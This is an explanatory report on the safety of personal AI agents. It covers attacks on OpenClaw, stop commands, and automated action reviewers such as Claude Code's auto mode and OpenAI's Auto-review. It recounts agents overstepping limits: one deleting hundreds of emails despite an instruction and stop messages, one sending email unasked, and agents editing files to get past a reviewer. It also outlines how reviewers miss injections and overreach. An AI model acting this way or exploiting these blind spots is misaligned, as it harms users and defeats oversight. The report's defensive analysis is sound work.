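Someone who never exposed the gateway or installed a skill could still be at risk from an old version. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes an attack that began when the user visited a malicious web page. The page could make the control panel send the attacker its stored token, and the attacker could then switch off the agent's safety controls and run commands on the computer. The attack worked even on gateways that listened only on loopback, so an internet scan would have missed these users. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw on January 30, which gave users four days to update before researchers made the method public on February 3.

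Keeping up with security updates was hard. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between January 31 and April 15, more than six a day. One release can fix many flaws, so users didn't need six updates a day, but three versions came out between January 30 and February 2. Updates could also stop a working agent. After the January 30 release, anyone who had been running the gateway without authentication had to set a token or password.

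In SecurityScorecard's February research, 78% of the exposed copies of OpenClaw still carried one of the project's two earlier names. The project had taken its final name only about ten days before, so many owners may have been no more than two weeks behind on updates. That delay would be unremarkable for most household software, but for OpenClaw it meant missing the fixes for several serious flaws.

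On February 23, OpenClaw (2026) added an automatic updater but left it off by default, so users must follow the project's news or remember to check for updates. There is a case for leaving it off, since an unattended update can break an agent that someone relies on, and a compromised update would reach everyone at once.

### Experts make these mistakes too

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The testers, who were specialists in this kind of risk, had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environments to the internet.

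Companies may also own many of the exposed copies of OpenClaw. Constantinescu mentions reports that many appeared to come from corporate rather than hobbyist addresses, but this is weak evidence because a hobbyist's rented server also appears under a company's address. *InferD* gives a better example in Ray, which engineers use to run programs across many computers. Attackers exploited Ray's control interface in a large campaign known as ShadowRay.

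*InferD* argues that such exposure is "not simply carelessness", because the software's makers assume that it will run on a trusted network and leave the operator to provide one. Exposure is the predictable result when the operator doesn't. The argument applies only partly to OpenClaw, which did ask for authentication beyond loopback, but it fits the Docker script well.

### Whether defaults work better than advice

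OpenClaw users have plenty of safety advice. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) is a guide for students and office workers that sorts the dangers into seven groups. The software includes a command that audits the user's settings, and its documentation lists more than a dozen settings with "dangerously" in their names. However, the guide and the command help only users who look for them.

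A comparison with similar software suggests that people who put software on the internet are more likely to protect it when the software requires them to. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) reports that Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, has no built-in authentication, so users have to add protection themselves. *InferD* cites a scan of 320,102 publicly reachable model services, built with 15 software packages, in which authentication was widely absent. By contrast, most of the exposed OpenClaw copies that Censys found required a token. The two groups of users may differ, however, and neither source gives the exact shares for OpenClaw and Ollama needed for a proper comparison.

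Home routers and cameras are an older example. Many manufacturers shipped them with a standard password and left owners to change it. In 2016 the Mirai malware spread by trying about 60 factory-set logins, and Antonakakis and colleagues (2017) estimated that it infected 600,000 devices at its peak. Some of those devices gave owners no easy way to change the password, so Mirai is better evidence that bad defaults cause damage than that owners ignore advice.

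Google's rollout of two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password, is closer to a test. Google had offered it since 2011, but in January 2018 one of its engineers said that fewer than 10% of active accounts used it. In 2021 Google began turning it on automatically. By February 2022 it had enrolled more than 150 million people, and it reported that compromises among those accounts had fallen by half. Google started with accounts that already had a backup method, such as a phone number, so the results might have been worse for other users. Even so, automatic enrolment reached more people in months than encouragement had in years.

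An agent's defaults are harder to get right than two-step verification, which adds a few seconds to login and rarely stops people from doing what they want. An agent with tight defaults can do less, which gives its user a reason to loosen them, as many programmers did when they wrote broad standing rules. Similarly, OpenClaw's Docker script listens widely because the user's browser couldn't otherwise reach the agent. A better default also protects only people who install a version that has it, and in February most of the exposed copies were older than the fixes.

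## Can one person notice trouble and stop the agent in time?

Even a carefully configured agent will sometimes do the wrong thing, and its user then has to notice and stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, saw her OpenClaw agent deleting her email but couldn't stop it from her phone.

### Summer Yue's inbox

According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had performed well on a small test inbox for weeks. Yue then connected it to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the automatic summarising of older context. By her account, compaction dropped her instruction, and the agent started deleting emails.

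Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and described her screenshot of the chat. The screenshot shows the agent running bulk commands, including one labelled "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The commands continued, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and killed its processes by hand. TechBriefly reported that more than 200 emails were lost.

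Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). Testing on a small inbox first was sensible, but it couldn't reveal a failure that occurs only in a large one. The explanation rests on Yue's own account, and CoClaw notes that OpenClaw's documentation doesn't confirm her exact setup or that compaction caused the loss.

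Whatever the cause, the only safeguard against deleting Yue's mail was an instruction in the chat. Read-only access would have prevented the deletions and been enough for the job, since she had asked only for suggestions.

OpenClaw's code suggests why her messages failed. At the time, the software aborted a run only if the user's whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. Anything else went to the model as ordinary text. None of Yue's messages matched, though a bare "stop" might have worked. Soon afterwards, OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* added "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything" to the list. A test in that change still required the software not to abort on "do not do that". The developers then added that phrase too, according to OpenClaw's release notes (2026).

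The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, has more entries but omits "wait". The whole message must still match an entry, so "stop, you're deleting everything" would presumably go to the model. By default, OpenClaw delivers such a message only after the current tool calls finish. If one of those calls is a script that processes the entire inbox, the message arrives after the damage is done. Even then, the model must read and obey it. A stop request is dependable only if software outside the model acts on it, and a frightened person typing on a phone may not remember which words trigger that software.

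### What each kind of stop leaves running

To stop the agent, a user can send it a message, use a control outside the agent, revoke its credentials, or cut its power or network. Each of these can leave something running.

| How the user stops the agent | What it ends | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Message to the agent | The current run, if the software recognises the message or the model obeys it | Background programs and scheduled jobs |
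| Control outside the agent, such as a stop button or a shutdown command | The current run or the whole program | Sub-agents after some kinds of stop, and saved schedules |
| Revoking its credentials | Further use of that account | The agent itself, its other accounts and any copied data |
| Cutting power or network | With power off, everything on that machine; with the network off, its online actions | Agents in the cloud, messages already sent and saved schedules |

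According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, sending "/stop" cancels the current run and its sub-agents, which are helpers that the main agent starts for parts of a task, and reports how many sub-agents it failed to stop. Another of OpenClaw's stop commands leaves sub-agents running. Stopping programs that the agent has started in the background takes a separate command. OpenClaw's instructions are to ask the agent to run it, so stopping those programs depends on the agent carrying out the request.

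OpenClaw stores scheduled jobs in a database, so they survive a restart. A user who stops a bad run at midnight may find the same job running again the next night.

Shutting down the whole program is harder than it looks. If a Mac user has set OpenClaw to keep running in the background, quitting the app doesn't stop the agent's gateway, according to OpenClaw's *Gateway on macOS*. This setting is off on new installations. When a user requests a proper shutdown, OpenClaw confirms only that it has scheduled the stop, and unfinished work gets a grace period. To keep the Mac from starting the service again, the user also needs the "--disable" option.

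Killing the process, as Yue did, might not stop the agent in the current Mac app. The app restarts a crashed gateway after one second, and it might treat a killed process as a crash. Recently interrupted sub-agents then resume without a new prompt. These features are meant to keep a crash from ruining a long task, but they also make the agent harder to stop.

Cutting the power to a home machine stops an agent running on it, but doesn't stop Muse, dots or Google's agent when they run in their companies' data centres. Disconnecting the home machine from the internet cuts its agent off from online accounts, but a script the agent has already started can keep deleting local files.

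A non-expert whose agent runs on a home computer would probably do best to switch off the computer, then use another device to revoke the agent's access to email and payments before switching the computer back on. With a hosted agent, the equivalent is to press the company's stop button, then revoke access at the email provider or bank. In both cases, the user has to look for saved schedules afterwards.

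### Did Instinct keep reading a disconnected inbox?

Reports in August 2026 about Instinct, an invite-only personal assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology, suggested that even revoking an agent's access might not stop it. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) claimed that Instinct "continued accessing inboxes after access was revoked".

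Claire Vo, one of the testers, disconnected Instinct from her Google account and received a summary of her inbox hours later. When she asked why, the assistant replied that it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) points out that this doesn't prove Instinct kept fetching new mail. It could have written the summary from old copies. The assistant's explanation doesn't prove that it used stored copies, since a model can be wrong about how its own product stores data. A summary that mentioned an email received after the disconnection would be much stronger evidence of continued access.

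An agent that has only old copies of emails can reveal their contents, but it can't send or delete anything in the account. Revoking access may therefore have stopped Instinct from acting in Vo's mailbox without protecting the privacy of the mail it already held.

Another tester, Peter Yang, reported that Instinct wouldn't delete his Gmail records when he asked. The company later added a deletion tool, according to Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table*. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised on August 26, treats disconnecting and deleting as separate steps. Users can revoke Google access in the settings or by asking the agent, and can delete the Google data already collected by deleting their Instinct account. Some users also give the assistant passwords for other websites, and they have to change those themselves after disconnecting Google.

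### How much harm happens before the agent stops

When an agent does harm at a steady rate, the total depends on how long it continues:

harm before stopping = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to stop)

If an agent deletes two emails a second, and its user notices after 60 seconds and takes another 120 seconds to stop it, it will have deleted 360 emails. Yue's case was on a similar scale. If her agent deleted 200 emails in the three minutes covered by her messages, it averaged about one a second, though it may have started earlier or finished later.

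The other rows in this table vary the example.

| Situation | Rate of deletion | Time to notice | Time to stop | Messages deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User has to run to the machine | 2 a second | 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 360 |
| Stop button works from the phone | 2 a second | 60 seconds | 5 seconds | 130 |
| Software limits the agent to 10 deletions a minute | 10 a minute | 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 30 |
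| Slow agent works while the user sleeps | 1 a minute | 8 hours | 2 minutes | 482 |

A better stop button helps a lot when the user is already watching, but it would make almost no difference when the user is asleep, because nearly all the harm happens before anyone notices. If someone checks an agent once a day and a problem starts at a random time, it will go unnoticed for 12 hours on average. An agent deleting one message a minute would delete 720 in that time, even if the user could then stop it instantly.

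The formula also assumes that harm builds up gradually. A transfer of $9,000 to the wrong account does all its harm at once. The person overseeing the agent can notice the transfer only after the money has gone, so even a perfect stop button, pressed a second later, can prevent only the next transfer.

Katie Jacobs Stanton, an investor who tested Instinct, found that it had sent an email in her name without checking with her. She disconnected her email, which prevented further messages but didn't undo the one already sent. She said the email was innocuous, but a single email with a confidential attachment could have done serious damage.

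An irreversible action needs a check before it happens, and there may be few enough of them for one person to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls by customers' agents appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 300 actions a day would take two or three irreversible ones, and its user could spend a minute checking each. But a model classified the calls, and almost half of them were for software work. An agent that writes to people and pays bills probably takes a higher share of irreversible actions. If the share were 10%, checking 30 actions for a minute each would take half an hour a day.

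### Do experienced users step in more?

The same study has the best data on how often people interrupt a working agent, in this case Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions (a turn is the work the agent does before it next stops).

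Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for moments when the agent needs correcting. That is plausible, but the rise is small, and The Decoder concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic acknowledges that these users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

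Users may also interrupt an agent without having caught a dangerous action. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves. Neither the interruption rate nor the approval rate measures how many dangerous actions went through.

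These users could also oversee their agent more easily than most owners of a persistent agent can. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and programmers can test the result.

Later data show agents doing more work per instruction and beginners giving up more often when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt set off around 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A model rated each user's apparent understanding of the task. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Abandoning a coding session usually leaves the agent idle, but a persistent agent still has its schedules and account access after its owner gives up.

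The agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These pauses are especially useful to someone who isn't watching, but they happen only when the model treats something as uncertain, and Yue's agent kept deleting without asking.

### Reading about it afterwards

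Most owners of a persistent agent will find out what it did by reading about it later. Later review can't prevent the first harmful action, but it can help them notice sooner if the action continues or repeats.

The most complete source is the log, which the software records as the agent works. OpenClaw records every scheduled run and lets users open full transcripts. But few non-experts will read pages of tool calls, and most of these calls appear in the chat only if the user turns on a more detailed display. Yue could see the delete commands in her chat, which is probably how she noticed. With a less detailed display, she might have seen nothing until the agent had finished.

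A daily summary is much easier to read, but the agent usually writes it. A ten-line summary of 300 actions has to leave most of them out, and the agent chooses which. An agent that has lost an instruction also has no reason to report breaking it. Yue's agent could have truthfully reported that it had cleared old mail from her inbox, and only someone who remembered forbidding this would have seen the problem.

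After Yue stopped the agent, it acknowledged that it had violated her instruction and apologised, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. She already knew about the deletions by then, so the apology isn't evidence that the agent would have reported them unprompted.

Users can check a summary against records that the agent doesn't write, such as a bank statement or the sent and deleted folders in their email. The bank statement is safer, because an agent with full access to a mailbox could also change what is in those folders. Many banks can send a phone alert after every payment, which reduces the time to notice a wrong payment from a day to a few minutes and works even if the agent's report leaves the payment out.

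## Can an automated reviewer take over the approvals?

A bank alert arrives after the money has gone, so preventing a wrong payment requires a check beforehand, at whatever hour the agent tries to pay. A program can do this without getting tired, so developers have begun to replace approval prompts with automated reviewers. Muse and dots have automated checks too, but the best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it began as a research preview on March 24, 2026 and became available to all Claude Code users in July. It became the default on several plans a month later.

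### How auto mode decides

Most of the agent's actions never reach the reviewer. Anthropic lets the agent read and search files without a check, because reading changes nothing. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, since programmers usually keep old versions and can undo an edit. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

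The reviewer is a language model that checks each action once or twice. On the first check, it answers only yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt, and anything it allows runs immediately. If it would block the action, it does a slower second check and reasons through the case before deciding. In March, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions taken by agents working for Anthropic's staff. The second check cut that to 0.4%, but it also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had stopped. On 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

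The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. If an agent about to delete a folder wrote that the user had already agreed, a reviewer that read the claim might accept it. An outsider's hidden instructions would arrive in the tool results, so leaving those out keeps the instructions away from the reviewer. A separate program scans the results and adds a warning if it finds something suspicious. When Anthropic included the agent's explanations and the tool results, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. Given only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the least overreach but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

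Anthropic accepts that this design hides some useful facts. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job called abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to answer them. In March, the software ended such a run at that point, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This helps a user who wants the job finished by morning, but it also gives an agent that keeps attempting the wrong action more chances to get it past the reviewer.

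### The record from March to August

The 17% is the most informative of Anthropic's own figures because the 52 actions were real. Each came from a session in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a model to catch too. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement on running with no checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

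By August the testing also included synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had inserted into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the reviewer more facts about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The reviewer also improved on a set of attacks that Apollo had not shared. It caught about half of the attacks in that set that it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

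The best-looking result is on prompt injection, but it is due mostly to the models' own resistance rather than to the reviewer. Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or about two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, so an attacker who targeted the current ones might do better. Someone whose household agent runs on a weaker model couldn't expect the same result just from adding a reviewer.

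### Were the auto mode sessions really safer?

In Anthropic's figures from real use, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This seems to be direct evidence that auto mode does better than people. A grading model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if its severity score was 7 or more, as with deleting rows from a company's live database. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

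However, these are percentages of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, and the systems may flag one mode more readily than the other. As a hypothetical example, suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the systems flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode. At the published percentages, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so manual approval would do slightly better. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

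The users also chose their own mode. Auto mode was still a preview in May and June, so the people trying it may have been more skilled, or may have kept their riskiest work in manual mode. All the users in the comparison had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Auto mode may be much safer, but the comparison is weak evidence for that.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released a similar reviewer, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex runs in a sandbox, an area of the computer where it can change only certain files and, by default, has no network access. The reviewer checks only the agent's requests to do something outside those limits. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. A user approving by hand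 would be prompted for each of the other 720. The reviewer approves 713 of them and refuses seven. After four of those refusals the agent finds a safer way, and after the other three it stops and asks the user.

OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's, though the extra text could also mislead it. According to *Auto-review*, it normally reads the agent's visible updates and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can look up missing facts. In OpenAI's tests, it refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections in the most serious categories.

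Trajectory Labs also tested Codex, where the reviewer made a large difference. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with no checks and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version shortly before Anthropic published these figures, which may do better. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide guarantees.

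### When the right and wrong targets look alike

The worst results come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test by researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich. They gave Claude Code 128 requests for routine chores, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer cluster or deleting old files. The user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when another job, which the agent must leave alone, has almost the same name. Fixed rules determined which items each request covered.

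The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those through, or 81%. The reviewer never checked 51 of the 115. When the agent couldn't find the proper command, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored items, and auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder. The reviewer checked the other 91 unauthorised actions and allowed 64 of them, or 70%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 legitimate actions it checked. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode on, compared with 38 with no checks.

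The reviewer missed 81% of unauthorised actions when the user gave an explicit command, 73% when the wording was somewhat vaguer, and 88% when the user said only that something "could use attention", so vague wording doesn't explain most of the misses. The similarity of the targets probably mattered more. The reviewer doesn't see tool results, so it can't tell whether the agent is cancelling the user's own job or a colleague's. Ji and colleagues point out that checking authorisation properly would require information that auto mode deliberately withholds from its reviewer.

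The 81% comes from a test of one model in April, before the improvements that followed Apollo's attacks. Another model judged most of the outcomes. A person rechecked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 44, and the six disagreements would barely change the 81%.

### Why the miss rates differ so much

| Reviewer and date of results | Dangerous actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review, April | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |
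| Auto mode, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August | Synthetic attacks on coding sessions, after improvements | 7% |
| Auto-review, April | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, August | Clearly dangerous commands also shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Auto mode, March | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Auto mode, April | Actions on similar-looking targets | 81%, or 70% of those it checked |

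The reviewers do best when the danger is visible in the command itself. Uploading a file of passwords to an unknown website is alarming no matter who asked for it, but cancelling a job is harmful only if it is the wrong job, which the command doesn't show. The 81% also counts actions that the reviewer never checked, while several of the other tests present each dangerous action to the reviewer directly. Ji and colleagues warn against reading their figure as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose cases close to the boundary.

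The miss rate for any one user therefore depends on the mix of dangerous actions. Suppose an agent attempts 20 in a year. If 18 are as obvious as the testers' commands and two are mix-ups like those in the Hong Kong and Zurich test, three or four would get past the reviewer. If there are ten of each, about eight would get past. Nobody has measured the mix for household agents, but a large part of their work is sending, paying, booking and deleting, and most of those actions are harmful only if the agent has the wrong person, amount or item.

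### Judging whether the user agreed

Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its reviewer had missed in March. In most of them, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a programmer might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent would then overwrite the project's shared history, which the request didn't cover. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

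People at home often make vague requests. Someone who says "sort out the hotel" may want a later check-in time, but the agent may cancel a non-refundable booking to make a new one. A reviewer has to decide whether the request covered the cancellation. If it interprets requests too broadly, it misses overreach, and if it interprets them too strictly, it blocks much of what the user wanted.

Once auto mode has blocked an action, it now takes the strict approach and requires the user to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough unless the user also names the branch that the agent will overwrite. This is easy for some household actions, such as "pay Dave's Plumbing $240". It is much harder when the user doesn't know what the danger is. A person who tells an agent to share the holiday photos may not realise that anyone with the link can open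 the folder, so they can't knowingly approve that detail.

The reviewer also relies on the user to make sensible requests. *Ajar* (2026), a test of several agent defences, found that auto mode allowed every call presented to it when the instruction came from the user's own input. *Ajar* used that result to check its method, so it isn't a full measurement. Since August, Anthropic has also described data theft as a category the reviewer is designed never to approve. Still, a user who unknowingly asks for something harmful should expect much less protection than one whose agent tries it unprompted.

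The reviewer also takes account of limits that the user sets in conversation. It treats "wait until I review" as a reason to block, and the agent can't lift the limit by deciding that the condition has been met. This would have been a useful second check on the agent in Summer Yue's inbox. But the reviewer rereads the conversation for each check, so compaction can remove the instruction for both the reviewer and the agent. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must not happen.

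### Auto mode for people who don't write code

On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Many of these users have never seen a shell command. In September, Anthropic had begun making Cowork, its agent for office and personal tasks, available from any Claude conversation, according to its *Release notes*. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but the August data cover only Claude Code.

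For a non-expert, handing approvals to an automated reviewer is probably an improvement when the danger is obvious. Paid testers mostly approved the planted commands, while an automated reviewer catches commands of that kind 89% of the time. Few people at home would read prompts more carefully than those testers for long. The case is weaker for actions that depend on the user's own affairs, because published tests of these either don't exist or had discouraging results.

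Auto mode ignores very broad permissions in Claude Code, but in Cowork the reviewer doesn't screen tools that the user has set to "Always allow" unless the maker of the app's connection has marked them as destructive, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. Matt Robb's address reached a stranger through a permission of the same name in Muse. A Cowork user who chose "Always allow" for a messaging app might get no automated check on what the agent told people.

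Cowork still requires the user's permission to permanently delete a file, but not when the agent operates the computer's screen directly. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits Claude from making purchases or permanently deleting email in the browser in any mode. These limits don't depend on anyone's judgment of what the user meant.

Anthropic also advises Cowork users to switch to manual approval for sensitive accounts and for actions where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as sending messages or making purchases. It tells them not to schedule tasks that do these things. The advice is sensible, but someone who followed it would have an agent that mostly reads, drafts and summarises overnight. Much of what companies now advertise persistent agents for would still need the user present.

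Professionals set similar limits. For *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers who use auto mode for nearly everything. One reviews each comment on a colleague's code before the agent posts it. Another has configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages. A third checks every step by hand when the agent works on live systems. Because these customers already like the product, their caution is stronger evidence than their praise. A household user could copy the rule about messages if the app offered it as a simple switch.

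### A permitted action with hostile contents

Even a better reviewer might not stop an attack that Simon Willison described in his August response to Anthropic's results. A project's instructions could tell the agent to install a helper program before running the project's tests. Programmers install such programs every day, so the reviewer has good reason to allow it. If the helper is malicious, it can steal any data the agent can reach. Willison wrote that he wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could prevent this.

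Auto mode blocks some of the riskier ways of fetching and running code and might catch a particular case, but his general point holds, because the command "install this" doesn't show a reviewer what the program does. A non-expert would meet the same problem when adding a skill or plugin. The fake trading tools on OpenClaw's marketplace had ordinary descriptions, and an agent could install one by doing just what its user asked.

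Willison prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that would cause harm in the wrong hands. If an agent can reach only a folder of recipes, a stolen copy would do little harm even if every check fails. His objection also limits what the 720 failed injections can prove, since the 72 test scenarios cover only the kinds of attack their designers included.

### What is lost when nobody asks the user

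In the test with planted commands, people caught only six of the 116 that auto mode allowed, so removing human approval seemed to sacrifice almost no protection. But those testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no private knowledge to draw on. Someone using an agent at home might know that the second calendar is their sister's and that "the usual plumber" changed in June. An automated reviewer that receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands won't have either fact unless somebody has mentioned it.

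Auto mode also makes the agent less likely to ask questions, because Anthropic designed it to nudge Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification. Claude still asks if the user's request depends on it. This saves hours for a programmer running tests overnight, but when an agent is unsure which of two Davids should get an invoice, answering a question is less trouble for the user than dealing with an invoice sent to the wrong one.

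Sending doubtful cases back to the user helps only if the user answers well, and most of Anthropic's testers did not. A request for permission invites a quick yes. The user can't answer by habit in the same way when the question requires a fact, such as "Is this calendar yours alone, or does your family use it?" Ji and colleagues suggest something close to this for risky actions that the user may well have authorised, where the software would ask for confirmation rather than refuse.

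The user could handle more questions of this kind. In OpenAI's example, the agent stopped to ask three times in 10,000 actions. At that rate, a busy household agent taking 300 actions a day would ask about once every 11 days. Household work would probably raise more doubts than programming does, but even ten times as many questions would mean only about one a day.

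## Which safeguards does the developer have to build in?

A user can give proper thought to one question a day only if something else handles the agent's other 299 actions. Automated reviewers can handle many of them but sometimes make mistakes. Containment, meaning technical limits on what an agent can reach, applies regardless of what the agent or its reviewer decides. The developer has to build and maintain these limits if the work needs expertise the user doesn't have or constant attention, or if the right limits are the same for every user.

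The developer has to build in the safeguards that require training or constant attention, since most users can't write firewall rules or watch a log while they sleep. The developer should also choose the settings where one answer suits everybody, because if ten million users each had to choose, some would get it wrong. Users keep the decisions that depend on their own affairs, such as whether the agent may touch a savings account. Many safeguards involve both, as when the developer builds a spending cap and starts it low, and the user decides whether to raise it.

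In OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, a business has an administrator who controls access, write actions, logging and spending. A household has no one in that role. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, offers a way to divide the work. Its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls agent security a shared responsibility. Companies that offer agents to the public handle isolation, narrow access and monitoring, while users decide what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant. Under the test above, developers have slightly more responsibility, because they also answer for the permissions an agent starts with.

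### Limiting what the agent can reach

With **an isolated machine**, each agent runs on its own computer, usually a virtual one. The agent can use only the files and programs on that machine and whatever the user attaches to it. If the agent runs a command that deletes everything, the user's laptop is unaffected. Building such a machine takes expertise and the same design suits every user, so this is the developer's job.

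Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains why the company isolates Cowork more strictly than Claude Code. Programmers can usually read a shell command, so Claude Code could start out by asking them to approve commands. Most Cowork users can't read one, and Anthropic argues that the boundary should be absolute where a decision needs expertise the typical user lacks. Cowork therefore runs its code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, using software that comes with macOS and Windows. That code can access the folder the user picked and almost nothing else on the disk.

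Isolation doesn't protect the accounts a user connects. Even a perfectly isolated agent can empty a mailbox if it has permission to delete mail. Isolation can also fail. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that a flaw could have let a Muse user get from their own virtual machine into sensitive internal Meta databases. Meta fixed the flaw before launch, and no user could have found or fixed it.

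**Hidden credentials** keep passwords out of the model's context. When the model requests a login to an airline's site, separate software fills in the password. The model therefore can't reveal the password, even if hidden text in a web page instructs it to. Muse applies the same idea to payments through a service that creates a card number for a single purchase, so a thief who copied the number afterwards couldn't use it.

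OpenAI's dots have been able to sign in to websites with saved logins since December 2, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). Saved logins prevent theft of the password but not misuse of the account. The user approves the login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. OpenAI also warns that this protection doesn't cover a password that someone pastes into the chat.

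**Separate read and write access** lets an agent read data without being able to change it. Cowork offers three settings for a folder: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. One of Google's permission levels for Gmail similarly lets an app read, send and bin messages but not delete them permanently, and the agent's developer chooses which level to request. Only the user knows whether they want the agent to send mail, so the developer should offer the choice and start with the narrower setting.

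Even read-only access is risky if the agent has some other way to send data out. **Control of outgoing traffic** addresses this risk. A proxy, which is a program between the agent's machine and the internet, blocks any request to a destination that isn't on a permitted list. According to xAI's *Teams and enterprises*, a company's administrator decides which domains its agents' computers can reach. Few people at home could write such a list, and it needs regular updates, so the developer has to maintain it.

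A list of destinations can still be too generous. An outside report to Anthropic showed how an attacker could get files out of Cowork through an approved address:

1. The user's folder contained a malicious file with hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
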